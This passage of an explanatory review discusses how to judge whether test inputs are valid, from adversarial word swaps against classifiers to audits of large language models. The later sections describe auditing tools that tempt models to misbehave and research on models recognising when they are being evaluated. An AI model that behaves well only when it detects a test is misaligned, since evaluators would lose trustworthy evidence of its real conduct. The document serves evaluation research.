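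The logarithm of perplexity is the average negative log-likelihood per word, so perplexity is a density score and shares the limits of density scores for images. For example, a sentence repeated ten times is easy to predict, though few users would write it. Perplexity also doesn't measure whether the label is still correct. "Childish sense of humour" is a common phrase, so the altered review would probably pass a perplexity check.

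*AEON* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2022) scores generated text using BERT, a language model that predicts a hidden word from the words on both sides. It hides each word in turn and records the probability that BERT gives that word. The score is a weighted sum of the lowest probability (0.6) and the average probability (0.4), so that a single very odd word isn't averaged out. Measured against people's judgements of naturalness, this score had an average AUC of only 0.63.

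### Embedding similarity

An embedding is a vector that a trained network assigns to a word or a sentence. Testers compare the seed with the altered text by taking the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

Words that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors, even if they mean opposite things. Huang and colleagues found a cosine similarity of 0.846 between BERT's vectors for "reject" and "accept", and 0.978 between those for "Tom" and "Jack".

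Comparing whole sentences can also hide a change. As a simplification, suppose that a sentence's vector is the average of its word vectors, which all have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. Replacing one word of a 20-word sentence with an unrelated one then leaves a similarity of 19/20, or 0.95. For a 50-word review, it would be 0.98.

AEON therefore also compares short passages of about five tokens (words or parts of words) around each change, which helps with words that have several meanings. For example, one generator changed "100% charged" to "100% indicted" in a question about a phone. Comparing only the two words could miss the mistake, because they are synonyms in legal contexts. AEON's similarity score had an average AUC of 0.74 for detecting changes in meaning, higher than the ten other measures tested.

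### Entailment models

An entailment model reads two texts and predicts whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. If each text follows from the other, they should mean the same. Duan and colleagues use this as a filter for rewritten questions and captions, keeping a rewrite $t$ of the seed text $t_0$ only if

$$\min\{P(t_0 \Rightarrow t),\; P(t \Rightarrow t_0)\} \geq 0.80.$$

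This check should catch the childish film example, since neither sentence implies the other. It would also reject the change from "home" to "cinema", even though the sentiment label is still correct, so it can be too strict for some tasks.

The filter can also be too lenient. On a task about whether a statement is true of two pictures, the judge confirmed only about 77% of the apparent failures that passed the filter when just the text had been changed. Duan and colleagues explain that these statements often depend on counts and quantifiers. If a rewrite turns "at least two dogs" into "exactly two dogs", the answer changes from true to false for a picture of three dogs.

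Entailment models are themselves vulnerable to word swaps. When Morris and colleagues ran TextFooler on BERT models trained for entailment, it found a misclassified version of about 95% of the inputs. Many of those swaps probably changed the meaning, but with much stricter limits, TextFooler still succeeded on 7% of the inputs in one dataset and 15% in the other.

### What people made of altered text

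Morris and colleagues tested two synonym-swapping generators, TextFooler and GeneticAttack. For each combination of generator and dataset, they took 100 altered texts that fooled a sentiment classifier and asked ten crowd workers per text whether the changes preserved the original meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average was 3.28 for TextFooler and 2.70 for GeneticAttack, both below their threshold of 4. Morris and colleagues avoided asking how "similar" the texts were, because people tend to call two texts similar when they share most of their words.

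They then used people's ratings to set stricter limits for TextFooler. Swapped words needed a cosine similarity of at least 0.9, up from 0.5, and whole texts needed at least 0.98. A grammar checker also had to find no new errors. These are the results for short film reviews:

| Measure | TextFooler | With stricter limits |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning preserved, from 1 to 5 | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| Workers' accuracy at telling altered from real text | 69.2% | 58.8% |
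| Reviews for which it found a misclassified version | 86.6% | 10.6% |

Most of the original "successes" therefore depended on loose limits. High thresholds also reject some good swaps, and the study did not count how many, so the drop of 76 percentage points doesn't mean that 76% of the reviews had only invalid versions. Removing the grammar checker raised the success rate by only one percentage point, while removing the limit on word similarity raised it to 52.9%.

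Huang and colleagues looked directly at false alarms, which are reported failures where the expected label is wrong. They used four generators on five datasets to make 8,000 tests, and the classifiers failed 3,262 of these. Three workers judged each text in a sample of 500 failures:

- 44% were false alarms.
- 71% did not preserve the meaning.
- 57% were not natural enough.
- 15% were natural and preserved the meaning.

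At least 27% of the failures must have changed the meaning without changing the label, so a filter that requires identical meaning would discard many true failures. The paper also says that only 1,435 tests triggered real errors, but 1,435 is the estimated number of false alarms (44% of 3,262), which would leave about 1,800 real errors.

Filtering with AEON reduced the share of false alarms among reported failures from 44% to 26.2%. This is a useful improvement, but about one in four was still a false alarm.

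In the largest of these studies, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) showed 378 participants original reviews and reviews altered by nine word-replacing generators. Participants chose the dataset's label for 88.78% of the originals and 71.86% of the altered texts. The researchers conclude that people would put 28.14% of the altered texts in a different class, but participants also disagreed with the dataset's label for 11% of the originals. If participants misread altered texts just as often, the generators changed the correct class of about 22% of them.

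People chose the expected label for 87.5% of the texts from one generator but only 55.4% of the texts from two others, which is barely above chance. The share of changed words had no detectable effect on whether people chose the expected label, so limiting the number of changes is a poor safeguard.

Participants suspected that a computer had altered 60.33% of the altered texts and 21.43% of the originals. They suspected altered texts more often when they saw no grammar errors (73.0%) than when they saw some (44.6%), perhaps because people expect online reviews to contain mistakes. A filter that removes ungrammatical text may therefore remove some of the test inputs that look most human-written. Participants saw grammar errors in 38.9% of the altered texts, while an automated grammar checker found them in 17.7%.

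### Tests of large language models

These studies all used classifiers with a fixed set of labels. A large language model answers in free text, so a tester also needs a way to compare two answers. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) applied 36 metamorphic relations to three such models on four tasks, including question answering and sentiment analysis. The models violated the relation being tested in 18% of about 560,000 tests.

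The researchers examined 967 of these violations by hand and judged 62% to be true failures. They took about three violations from each combination of model, task and relation, so rare and common kinds count equally in the 62%. The rate among all violations could be quite different.

Most false alarms came from altered inputs that had changed too much or too little. One relation introduces a spelling mistake and expects the same answer, but in a question about Chile it turned "capital" into "apitpul", which a person might not understand either. A relation can also suit one task and not another. Replacing "tallest" with "highest" in a question about buildings doesn't change the answer, but replacing "great" with "superb" in a review can reasonably raise its sentiment score.

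Comparing the answers caused further errors. In question answering, 31% of the false alarms occurred because cosine similarity failed to match "unknown" with a phrase that meant the same thing. For the relation between Charles I and Charles II, both "son" and "successor" were correct, but the program treated them as a contradiction.

The survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) explains that many tasks for language models are open-ended and depend on context, so a weak metamorphic relation misses failures and a strong one raises false alarms. Language models can now write relations automatically, but someone still has to check that the relations are valid.

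### Which distribution should a prompt come from?

A digit classifier learns from an identifiable dataset, but a general language model learns first from a huge mixture of web pages, books and code, and then from example conversations and ratings of its answers. The mixture contains typos, spam, poetry and exam questions, so almost any prompt could count as in-distribution. The later data are much narrower, and outsiders rarely see them. A prompt can also be new to the model but ordinary for the user, such as a question about a contract that arrived this morning.

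Perplexity doesn't solve this problem. It measures how predictable a text is to one model, which may not be the model under test, and a prompt can be hard to predict simply because it contains unusual names or numbers.

A model's intended use is a better reference for judging whether test inputs are valid. A bank testing a customer assistant can compare its test prompts with messages that customers have sent. By that comparison, a misspelt, half-finished question about a card payment is realistic and a polished riddle is not, regardless of their perplexities. Morris and colleagues note that a sentence may look normal in a young child's homework but suspicious in an academic paper. Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that the right criteria depend on the use and the assumed attacker.

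Past messages are only a sample. A new product has no past messages, and even a year of messages may not include a rare emergency. Testers should be able to include such a case if they can explain how it could arise.

### How realistic are prompts written by models?

Language models now write many of the prompts used to test other models, and some studies measure how closely those prompts resemble real use. *PersonaForge* (2026) describes a system that simulates users in multi-turn conversations. Annotators read 64 transcripts, 16 from real users and 48 from three versions of the simulator, and judged whether each user was a person or an AI. They were right 51.6% of the time, close to chance.

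This is weaker evidence of realism than it seems. With 64 judgements, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points, so the result is compatible with an accuracy from 39% to 64%. Agreement between annotators was also no better than chance (a kappa of −0.04), which means they had no shared way of spotting a simulated user, though another judge might find a way to do so.

In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) use language models as the judges. They study Petri, a tool in which one model, the auditor, invents a scenario to see whether another model, the target, misbehaves. The auditor writes the user's messages and simulates the results of any software tools the target uses.

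One way to measure realism is to show a copy of the target model two transcripts, one from an audit and one from real use, and ask which is more realistic. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the model chooses the audit transcript. A model that couldn't tell the two kinds of transcript apart would choose the audit transcript about half the time.

Ahlqvist and colleagues also tried to make the audits more realistic. In their method, critique refinement, the auditor drafts four versions of each message or tool result. A copy of the target criticises each draft, and the auditor revises it. After a second round of criticism and revision, the copy picks the version that looks most like real use.

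| Target model | Win rate, ordinary audits | Win rate, with critique refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

The method helped with every target, but the audits remained easy to recognise. Some of the improvement may be specific to the judge, because copies of the same model guided the revisions and measured the result. Dola and colleagues had a similar problem because the same VAE guided their search and checked the images. Ahlqvist and colleagues acknowledge that they did not validate the win rate against human judgement.

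The win rate also depends on how well the judge can spot an audit. In a separate experiment with a different auditor, it was 3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 66% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The audits differed because each target responds differently, but Haiku 4.5 evidently tended to choose simulated conversations over real ones, so a win rate above 50% does not prove that the audits are realistic.

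Audits may look unrealistic because of their subject (few real users give a coding assistant an opportunity to sabotage a competitor) or because of how the auditor simulates the surroundings. To separate the two causes, Ahlqvist and colleagues started audits with the first message from 50 real coding sessions and compared each audit with the original session. Even with the same task, neither of their two methods alone (the second runs the target inside real coding software) reached a win rate of 20% against the original sessions on Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8. The simulated surroundings were therefore enough to make the audits look unrealistic.

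Making a test more realistic can make it less suited to its purpose. With GPT-5.5 as the target, a score for how closely the audit followed its instructions fell from 0.88 to 0.73 with critique refinement, and it fell less for the other targets. A revision that makes a conversation more ordinary can remove the temptation the audit was supposed to present, much as an image search can produce a convincing house number with the wrong digit.

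Tests that replay real conversations need much less simulation. Ahlqvist and colleagues describe two such methods. LURE adds a test prompt to the end of a real session, and a method from OpenAI has a new model continue real conversations with identifying details removed. Both need access to users' data.

### What it means if a model can tell tests from real use

Ahlqvist and colleagues cite work by Needham and others (2025) as evidence that leading models often recognise when they are being evaluated. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) looked for this recognition in the internal activations of six models, using a linear probe (a simple classifier) trained to separate evaluation prompts from prompts typical of real use. The probe's AUC at its best layer was above 0.7 for every model.

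Results like these amount to a statistical test of whether two sets of inputs differ. If a classifier can separate new examples from the two sets better than chance, the sets don't come from the same distribution. This doesn't show how they differ. The evaluation prompts may be longer, cover other topics or follow a fixed format. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information that distinguishes the sets, but not that the model uses it.

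Suppose every test prompt ends with "Answer A, B, C or D" and no user ever writes this. A classifier could perfectly separate test prompts from user prompts by those words alone. Each question may still be clear and have a correct answer, in which case a wrong reply is a true failure. Deliberately difficult questions would also differ from everyday ones, as a set of failures always differs from ordinary data.

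If the classifier fails to separate the sets, that doesn't prove validity either. The classifier may be too weak or have seen too few examples. Also, reviews like the one with the childish sense of humour could look exactly like real ones even if many of their expected labels were wrong.

How much a detectable difference matters depends on what the test is for. If a tester wants to know whether a model can solve an equation, the exam format is mostly harmless. But if the tester wants to know whether the model would misuse a password it finds during a task, the model may behave well only because it recognises the test, which would make its behaviour poor evidence about real use. That kind of test has to be realistic to be valid, even if the prompt is fluent and the correct behaviour is clear.

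Testers can check this with a metamorphic relation. They keep the task the same, add or remove the cue that reveals it is a test, and run the model many times on each version. If the model misbehaves more often without the cue, the original test underestimated how often it misbehaves. If the rates are the same, that cue probably doesn't matter, though the model may be responding to others that nobody has identified.
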